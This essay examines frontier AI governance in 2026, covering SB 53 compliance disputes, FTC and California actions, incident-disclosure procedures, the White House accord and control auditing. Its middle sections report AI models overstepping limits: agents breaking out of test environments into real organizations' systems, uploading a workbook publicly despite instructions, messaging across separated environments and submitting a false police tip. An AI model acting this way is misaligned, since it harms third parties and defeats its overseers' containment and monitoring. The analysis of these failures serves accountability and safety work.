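The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition is limited to incidents in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control.

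The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of model weights. The law does not set the thresholds or require outside testing. A company can change its framework at any time, but it must publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can include this summary in the model's system card. These summaries are meant to show that the company is using its framework, but the company writes them itself.

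The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company follows its framework, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception does not cover the duty to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misreads its framework and leaves out a safeguard may still break the law.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. The law does not specify how to count violations or provide for routine inspections. It protects employees who work on the gravest risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. Dave, the trust and safety worker who feared having to become a whistleblower, would have had this protection only if his job had involved such risks.

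Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. A California State Assembly committee had added a requirement for yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, later amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, and let companies submit their assessments of internally used models to the state confidentially instead of publishing them.

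In a letter to the state, OpenAI (2025) proposed that California treat a developer as compliant once it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California would have left it to others to check what the company did. A year later, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law it had opposed, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

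### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets OpenAI's own risk thresholds and safeguards. The rating meant the model might help cause significant harm through cyberattacks, especially automated ones.

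For models with this rating, the framework requires safeguards to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). In the model's system card, OpenAI added a condition. It wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The two readings differ in one case:

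| Reading of the rule for a model rated High | Model has long-range autonomy | Model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project, from the framework | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| OpenAI, in the system card | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, so the outcome depended on which reading of its safety framework was correct. The Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had used the system card to clarify it. It said the model had gone through its full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that its internal experts had confirmed this result.

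Several outside readers disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI appeared to be calling the criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan". Gallagher reports that the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found the wording unambiguous. She also reports that OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. If so, someone at OpenAI had noticed the mismatch before the release. That disclosure counts against deliberate concealment, but the company could have clarified the framework first.

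OpenAI's claim about autonomy is also open to doubt. The company has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests while it develops better ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Under OpenAI's reading, a model could therefore avoid the safeguards because of its results on a capability the company admitted it could not measure well.

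A court might have to decide whether the sentence in the system card explained the framework or changed it. If the sentence changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

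In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. It covers cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law at least three times, when it released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the three system cards gave a risk tier in any of the four categories, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

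Forlini describes the framework as a promise to give every new model a tier from one to three in each category, with specific safeguards for each tier, but OpenAI's text is looser. OpenAI defines tiers for only three categories and says its approach to harmful manipulation "remains exploratory". It promises to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to apply "appropriate" safeguards, without linking specific safeguards to specific tiers. It also promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, but does not specify that these details will include the tier. The missing tier numbers are therefore not clearly a violation, especially for manipulation, where OpenAI had not defined any tiers to publish.

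The charge is stronger for loss of control. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and likelihood of harm from this risk, and that it tests models before release to see whether they may have reached a new tier. If OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the result; if it did not, it failed to follow its framework. The system cards contain assessments under the older Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that policy has none for loss of control.

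For cybersecurity, the older assessments provide most of the missing information. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, and readers should learn at least as much about the danger from that rating as from a tier number.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements. This explains why the system cards use the older categories, but it does not answer the question about loss of control. OpenAI might have a better defense if the cards report tests for deception or sabotage under another heading, since the law does not require matching headings. OpenAI also wrote in the new document that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California law, so the document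 does more than explain the company's practices.

Outsiders cannot tell from a missing section in a system card whether OpenAI ran the tests without publishing the results or never ran them. In the first case, it had the control but failed to report on it, while the second is policy-practice decoupling. The Attorney General sued OpenAI two months later, but the introduction to the complaint is about agents that escaped during testing, not risk tiers.

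### A detailed policy beside a binding one

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. According to Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, the compliance document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, suggesting that the law would make every developer explain how it handles risks. Gallagher infers that the company designed the document to be easy to comply with, and she expects that an auditor would find it in compliance.

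OpenAI's second document, which it has designated for SB 53, changes what California can enforce. In February, Nolan described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. The safeguards at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex come from that framework, while the SB 53 document promises only appropriate safeguards. If the dispute happened again now, OpenAI could argue that it had complied with the law, even though leaving out those safeguards would break its voluntary policy.

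A voluntary policy can still have legal consequences, because SB 53 bans misleading statements in any document about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company falsely wrote that it had switched on a safeguard, the Attorney General could sue. But the company could openly drop a voluntary safeguard without violating the duty to follow its binding framework.

There are legitimate reasons for two documents. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law. It can also cover models below the law's computing threshold and use different definitions of catastrophic risk. A company might reasonably want to revise an experimental policy without having its lawyers justify every change.

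Although OpenAI's binding document is thinner in some respects, it covers loss of control and commits the company not to release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and whether a model has reached a threshold, partly through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It also wrote that it "may" consult outside experts. An Attorney General would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had broken either provision.

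### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

Suppose one developer promises to give outside testers at least ten working days with every new model, and a second promises to seek outside advice where appropriate. The first gives its testers eight days with one model. The second decides it does not need outside advice and never contacts any testers. Only the first has clearly broken its framework, even though its model received more outside testing, so its lawyers will probably suggest using the second developer's vaguer wording in future.

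OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance documents are what one would expect if companies reason this way. But companies also loosen policies for other reasons. Google DeepMind and xAI did so before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from its voluntary policy. xAI even kept its dishonesty limit in the first framework it wrote for the California law.

The penalties are also small. If each of the three system cards counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million, and Gallagher notes that the company's valuation was $730 billion. Fines of that size give a company little reason either to follow its framework or to weaken the wording. The cost of a lawsuit and the publicity around it may matter more.

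Researchers could test the argument by scoring each company's voluntary and binding documents on the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used. If the binding documents consistently scored lower on the same subjects, that would suggest liability makes companies more cautious about what they promise. The evidence would be stronger if companies covered by the law had also made their frameworks vaguer soon after it passed, while developers it doesn't cover had not.

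The policy writer Dean Ball, whose argument Gallagher summarizes, says the law's lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength. He thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. The history of xAI's dishonesty limit supports his argument. If legislators had written that limit into law in 2025, every developer would still have to meet it, even if the critics of the MASK test are right.

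But Ball's argument concerns who should write the standards. A company can write its own standards and still let someone else judge whether it has met them. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex called for someone outside OpenAI with the authority to decide what an existing sentence meant, not for a new technical standard. The audits that California dropped from the bill might have provided such a check without requiring legislators to choose any thresholds, though they would not have made vague frameworks any clearer.

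Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers should not write technical standards, but she wants developers to stop writing them too. Her model is American accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules for companies' accounts and a federal agency oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would define the results it wants and license private bodies that compete to develop ways of achieving them.

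Such bodies would face the same scientific problems as the developers. If OpenAI cannot reliably measure long-range autonomy, a standards board probably can't either, at least at first. But the board would not lose money by delaying a release over an unclear result. Competing private bodies might, if developers could choose the most lenient one, so much would depend on how strictly the government supervised them.

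### Safety claims as evidence of deception

A safety policy can cause legal trouble under federal consumer protection law as well as SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices whether or not they have promised to follow a framework. At the end of September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It had opened the investigation that summer.

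On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said they concerned potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Later that month, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from individuals at other AI companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has said that the investigation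 could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. None of these steps is a finding that a company broke the law, and the FTC has not said publicly which statements, if any, it considers deceptive.

The FTC generally treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The agency does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. A compliance officer who honestly ticks yes because her company has a written policy could therefore contribute to a deceptive claim.

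Suppose a company advertises that it monitors all its test environments around the clock. An AI agent escapes from one of them, and nobody notices for three days. Investigators could use the marketing material to establish what customers read, and the logs to check whether the company was monitoring that environment when it made the claim. If the logs show that the company had never connected the environment to its monitoring system, the advertisement becomes evidence of deception. If the company had advertised only that it took safety seriously, investigators would have found it much harder to prove the statement false. Consumer protection law can therefore reward vagueness too, although a company may also mislead customers by leaving out an important fact.

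California made a similar argument in court when it sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's office had opened an investigation of the company in September and served it with a subpoena by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The title page cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance law, not SB 53, although the unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other laws.

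OpenAI had made an assurance of this kind in its Frontier Governance Framework two months before the July incident that led to the suit. It wrote that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolated environments with limited outgoing connections. That sentence could be true despite the agents' escape, because OpenAI may have built and used isolation that then failed, and the words "by default" allow exceptions. But a customer could easily take the sentence to mean that the isolation worked. The state would have strong evidence that OpenAI misled people if internal records from May showed that staff already knew of serious weaknesses.

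OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If other companies have the same problem, that is a reason to investigate them too, but it does not make OpenAI's assurances accurate. Pusateri also said that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. The California Attorney General disputes this, alleging that OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

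## Test environments that were wrongly believed to be isolated

In at least four hacking tests in 2026, Anthropic told its Claude models that they had no internet access. The people running the tests believed this, but the machines were online, and the models broke into the systems of real organizations. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own reports, which give the dates and list checks that would have helped. California, by contrast, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how securely it tested its models.

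Before releasing a model, developers run hacking tests to learn how much damage it could do. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find a piece of information hidden on another machine in a simulated network. Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Safety therefore depended on isolation from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this kind of testing as "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

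### How the open connection came to light

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Earliest known incident, which nobody notices at the time |
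| April | Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic later reports in July |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins its review and stops all cyber evaluations |
| July 24 | It identifies three incidents |
| July 27 | It notifies the affected organizations and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment was involved |
| July 30 | It publishes a report |
| August | It finds the January incident |
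| August 31 | It publishes new requirements for test environments |
| September 9 | It discloses the January incident |

The April incident went undiscovered for at least 12 weeks, and the January incident for at least six months. By its July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

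The July review was incomplete. Anthropic explained in its September report that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an AI agent to search the records. The search missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. Staff found them while gathering records for an outside review by METR, so the January incident came to light partly because of that review.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic did not miss another case of the same kind, although the evidence would be stronger if the reviewer had not been another Claude model.

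### Who was responsible for the setting

Irregular built the tests. Anthropic attributes the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. Fortune (2026) describes it as a misconfiguration by Irregular. Both accounts could be right if the misunderstanding led Irregular to choose the wrong setting. The companies' contract and messages might show who was supposed to close the connection and who was supposed to check it. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but this does not establish who made the mistake.

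Anthropic acknowledged in July that both companies could have validated the connections before the tests, monitored the tests as they ran, and read the records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic had a particular reason to check the connections because it wrote the prompt (the instructions a model receives at the start of a test), which included a statement about internet access.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a major security effort in early April. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The earliest incident in the July report dates from the same month. "What this work missed was evaluations", the company wrote, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic therefore knew how to block outgoing traffic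 and was doing so on its own clusters, but had not made sure that the control covered a partner's machines.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September, the company conceded that it had been too confident about what the models believed, since its only evidence had been their own statements. It had thus relied on written statements about both the machines and the models. Further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing the task. Anthropic still thought that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

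### What a check would have cost and shown

An engineer could have logged in to one of the test machines and tried to open an outside website. The connection was open, so the page would probably have loaded, and the engineer would have known that the prompt was false. Anthropic's July and August reports do not estimate how long such a check would take, but one attempt takes a few minutes at most, and software can repeat it before every test. By comparison, each run in which Claude attacked a real organization involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

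A thorough check takes more work, because a test environment can have several machines and several routes to the internet. Anthropic's review of its training environments, which was much broader, gives some idea of the effort involved. In April, the company froze changes to those environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system and its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included misconfiguration, broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Most of that work had nothing to do with internet access, so checking only the connections should take far less work.

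Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. A sample can miss rare events. The three incidents reported in July involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random sample of 10% of the runs would have had a 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample about 6%. Reviewers might have had a better chance of finding the problem if they had looked for any contact with an outside address, since other runs on the same machines may have reached the internet without doing harm. Testing directly whether the machines could reach the internet would not have depended on which runs were in the sample.

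A successful check shows only that a particular machine could not reach the internet at a particular time. Someone may change the setting later, or a model may find a weakness that the check did not cover. Anthropic's new rules therefore call for verification before every evaluation, and for monitoring that can end a test and alert a person. Anthropic also asks partners to have the model probe the environment for weaknesses beforehand, under close supervision.

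Another rule is that evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open, the second sentence becomes false, but the instruction in the first still applies.

The faulty setting at Irregular was not the only one. When Anthropic examined its recent internal tests, it found various other misconfigurations that models had used. None had led to a break-in outside the test environment, but they suggest that routine checks would have found problems in Anthropic's own environments too.

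### Isolation that failed at OpenAI, and a connection left open on purpose

The same quick check might have found nothing wrong at OpenAI. Its models escaped through a software flaw that the company did not know about, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open. OpenAI had isolation in place, but it did not contain those models. To discover that beforehand, the company would have needed a much more demanding test, in which skilled people or another model tried to break out.

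Even so, better monitoring might have limited the damage. The unknown flaw is a fair explanation for the escape, but a weaker one for any failure to notice it quickly. The break-in lasted five days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI models. OpenAI later told Axios that it had lacked sufficient security controls to catch such incidents and that its models had improved faster than it expected.

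Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organizations. The institute already knew the model was online, so checking the connection would have revealed nothing new. Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

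### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, Anthropic reported a wider set of cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways the company did not intend, both in tests and in internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these cases into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form when the model should not have. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency involved, and described the real-world impact as minimal. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot easily check its assessment of the impact.

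The Philadelphia police publicly described a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. On July 18, Anthropic had the model invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). The model filled out a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about the murder. The police found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it. It had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

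CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the model submitted the form. The dates do not show how much of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip, which would call for better monitoring, and how much came afterwards, which would call for a better procedure for notifying people. In July, Anthropic had notified Irregular and the affected organizations three days after identifying the break-ins.

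Whatever should have prevented the model from submitting false information failed in this case. Isolation did not fail, since the task required real web pages. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behavior less likely and has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Cutting internet access is easier to check than a rule about which forms a model may submit, because an engineer can try to load a page and doesn't have to predict everything a model might do there. But it also makes tests less realistic. In July, Anthropic had called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access provides against the risks.

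### OpenAI's six reports and its deadlines

In September, after press reports of more misbehavior by its agents, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such incidents (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*). On September 16, OpenAI published a reporting procedure and six reports on its models' behavior.

Some of the six safety incidents OpenAI disclosed involved boundaries that it had set but not enforced. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a case in which AI agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting services, despite instructions to use only local files. Evidently nothing blocked the upload. Anthropic's preferred wording for prompts would not have solved this problem, because OpenAI had already phrased the boundary as an instruction. In another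 case, models exchanged messages between training environments that were supposed to be separate.

The earliest of the six incidents took place in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says all six reports cover behavior the company had "observed in the last six months". If that is accurate, OpenAI did not notice the October incident until mid-March at the earliest, more than four months later. The company may also have used the phrase loosely.

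Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected incident, and safety and alignment teams review it. The deadline then depends on how much investigation the incident needs:

| Track | Deadline for public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

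OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but legal and security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if others overrule them. Most of the ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues had no such formal route, though the final decision at OpenAI is still made inside the company.

Anthropic published its report on the July incidents four business days after identifying the break-ins, which would have met even OpenAI's shortest disclosure deadline. But incidents like these involve third parties and would probably go on OpenAI's slowest track, so the most serious cases may have the longest deadlines. A longer deadline makes sense because victims need time to secure their systems before anyone publishes the details. However, most of the delay at Anthropic came before anyone knew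 about the incidents, and a disclosure deadline can't shorten that period.

The procedure is voluntary and was a written control at its launch. OpenAI could show that it is in use by including in each report the dates when the incident happened, when an employee flagged it, and when reviewers assigned it to a track. Readers could then see whether the company met its deadlines and how long incidents went unnoticed.

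### Error or decoupling

The states of a control help distinguish these cases, which the word "escape" tends to run together:

| Case | Control | State at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | No internet access | Written in the prompt, but not built on the affected machines |
| OpenAI's July test | Isolation from the internet | Built and in use, but not working against those models |
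| OpenAI's agents with the workbook | Local files only | Written as an instruction, with no effective block on uploads |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | No internet access | Not adopted |
| Anthropic's test on live web pages | Limits on submitting real forms | Not working, if any existed |

Anthropic wrote that most of its cyber evaluations had no internet connection, so the company had built isolation but was not using it everywhere it was supposed to. In the affected environments, isolation resembled a scaffolded control, because it was described in the prompt and the test was designed around it, but nothing blocked the internet connection.

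Anthropic's case looks much more like an error than like decoupling, in which staff would have known about the connection and carried on using it. The false sentence was addressed to a model, not to a customer or regulator, so it won the company no approval. Anthropic also had nothing obvious to gain from leaving the connection open. It stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of a problem, looked for the same fault elsewhere, and corrected its public account when it found another incident.

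It is harder to explain as a simple mistake why several months of tests passed without anyone discovering that the prompt was wrong. Meyer and Rowan wrote that organizations often inspect little because everyone assumes that others are doing their jobs, and two companies that each relied on the other to isolate the machines would fit that description. They also thought that managers avoid inspection because it might expose an embarrassing gap, but nothing in Anthropic's reports suggests that anyone avoided checking for this reason. A simpler explanation is that nobody had a clear duty to test the setting, and the sentence in the prompt made a test seem unnecessary.

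OpenAI's July case differs because the company had told the public that its models ran in isolated environments, and such an assurance can win approval. But the isolation did exist, and failing against an unknown flaw does not by itself mean that a control was decoupled from policy.

Before August, Anthropic had apparently not required anyone to verify isolation before each evaluation. It now does, and it has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the same practices. A partner that agrees and then skips the check because a test is urgent would now be failing to carry out a written policy, and if skipping it became normal, that would be policy-practice decoupling. A signed commitment would not show whether the partner ran the check, so Anthropic would need a dated result from each environment showing that someone tried to reach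 the internet and could not.

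## The 2026 White House accord and outside auditors

Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked whether their test machines were online, but neither did. An outside auditor's job is to make such checks without helping to run the control. On September 29, 2026, six AI developers promised President Trump that they would bring in outsiders to do this.

### Four steps without legal force

The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, were not among them. The two-page document is known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. In it, the companies agree that anyone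 who trains and releases frontier models should take four steps:

1. Run internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the power to make sure that these controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
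3. Work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", in the words quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), who assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work and receive reports from everyone involved, including the auditor.

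Banks and listed companies have long organized their financial controls in a similar way. The third step is the important addition for AI developers, because the White House set up no outside check on the 2023 promises.

The accord has no legal force and creates no new regulatory requirements, though the companies accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. The White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called it "a statement of principles". Trump expected the companies to police each other and said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", though the third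 step asks outsiders to attempt something close to that.

In early October, Trump named four officials to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It began work later that month by telling developers to report incidents, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it would have to rely on publicity, the President's influence, or agencies that can investigate and sue.

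Reactions depended largely on what people thought of self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg presented the accord as a beginning, not "the only thing we will ever do".

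### The deadlines

The accord had no dates, but in early December, after a meeting with the task force, the companies agreed to five deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them, and names SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
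| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These commitments are much easier to check than the accord. In January, a reporter can ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a public deadline.

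But a company could meet all five deadlines with scaffolded controls. It would need only a team, a signed contract, a published plan, a written standard and an attempt to schedule a meeting. None of the deadlines requires a safeguard to be operating on a model, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. Some of the companies already have many such safeguards, so the deadlines may understate what is in place. But the deadlines measure preparation, which is reasonable for the first four months of a program but not for the second year.

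The order of the deadlines could also cause trouble, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards. An auditor who arrives early may help a company write a better standard, but she would then be assessing rules she helped write.

### How auditors test a control

Accountants who audit a company's financial controls assess the design and operation of each control separately. *Design effectiveness* means that the control would prevent or catch the problem if competent people applied it as written. *Operating effectiveness* means that people applied it throughout the period under review.

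Suppose an AI company has a rule that anyone who leaves the research team loses access to the model weights within one day. To test the design, an auditor reads the rule and traces one departure from beginning to end. She might find that the personnel system automatically closes the person's account on the main servers, but that nobody connected it to the backup servers. The design is then inadequate, even if access to the main servers has always been removed on time.

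To test the operation, she gets a list of everyone who left the team during the year, picks 25 names, and compares the day each person left with the day their account closed. The list should come from the personnel department, because the security team's list may leave out people it forgot. She can also interview staff, watch them work, and repeat the check herself. Under the American auditing standards for public companies' financial controls, interviews alone are not enough evidence that a control works, so a compliance officer's "yes" on a questionnaire would not be enough either.

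Cloud providers and other technology companies use the same distinction in SOC 2 reports, which they commission to reassure customers about security. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, and an independent accounting firm writes the report. In a Type 1 report, the firm gives its opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, it also gives its opinion on whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists its tests and any failures it found. A company could include a control it switched on on Monday in a Type 1 report dated Tuesday, but it would need months of records for a Type 2 report.

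A Type 2 report therefore gives readers more detail about individual controls than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does. But the company chooses which systems the report covers and which subjects it includes beyond security, which is required. The company also designs its own controls to meet the criteria. A control that operated all year may still fail against a capable attacker, so the audit does not replace hiring a team to try to break in.

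In the third step of the accord, an outside auditor tests operating effectiveness by assessing whether controls are "operating as intended" by the company. If a company intends its monitoring software to read 1% of what its AI agents do, and the software reads 1%, an auditor who followed only the wording of that step would have no reason to object, even though the software may miss nearly everything. The accord doesn't prevent auditors from also assessing whether the controls are well designed, and a company that wanted a useful report would ask them to.

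If a company adopts its minimum standards on January 31, 2027, an auditor who wants six months of records under those standards can't finish before the end of July. Any favorable report issued that spring will be closer to a Type 1 report.

### What 25 or 60 checks can reveal

An auditor seldom has time to examine every case, so she examines a sample. If a control fails in a share *p* of all cases, one randomly chosen case will look fine with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent random checks all look fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

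1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

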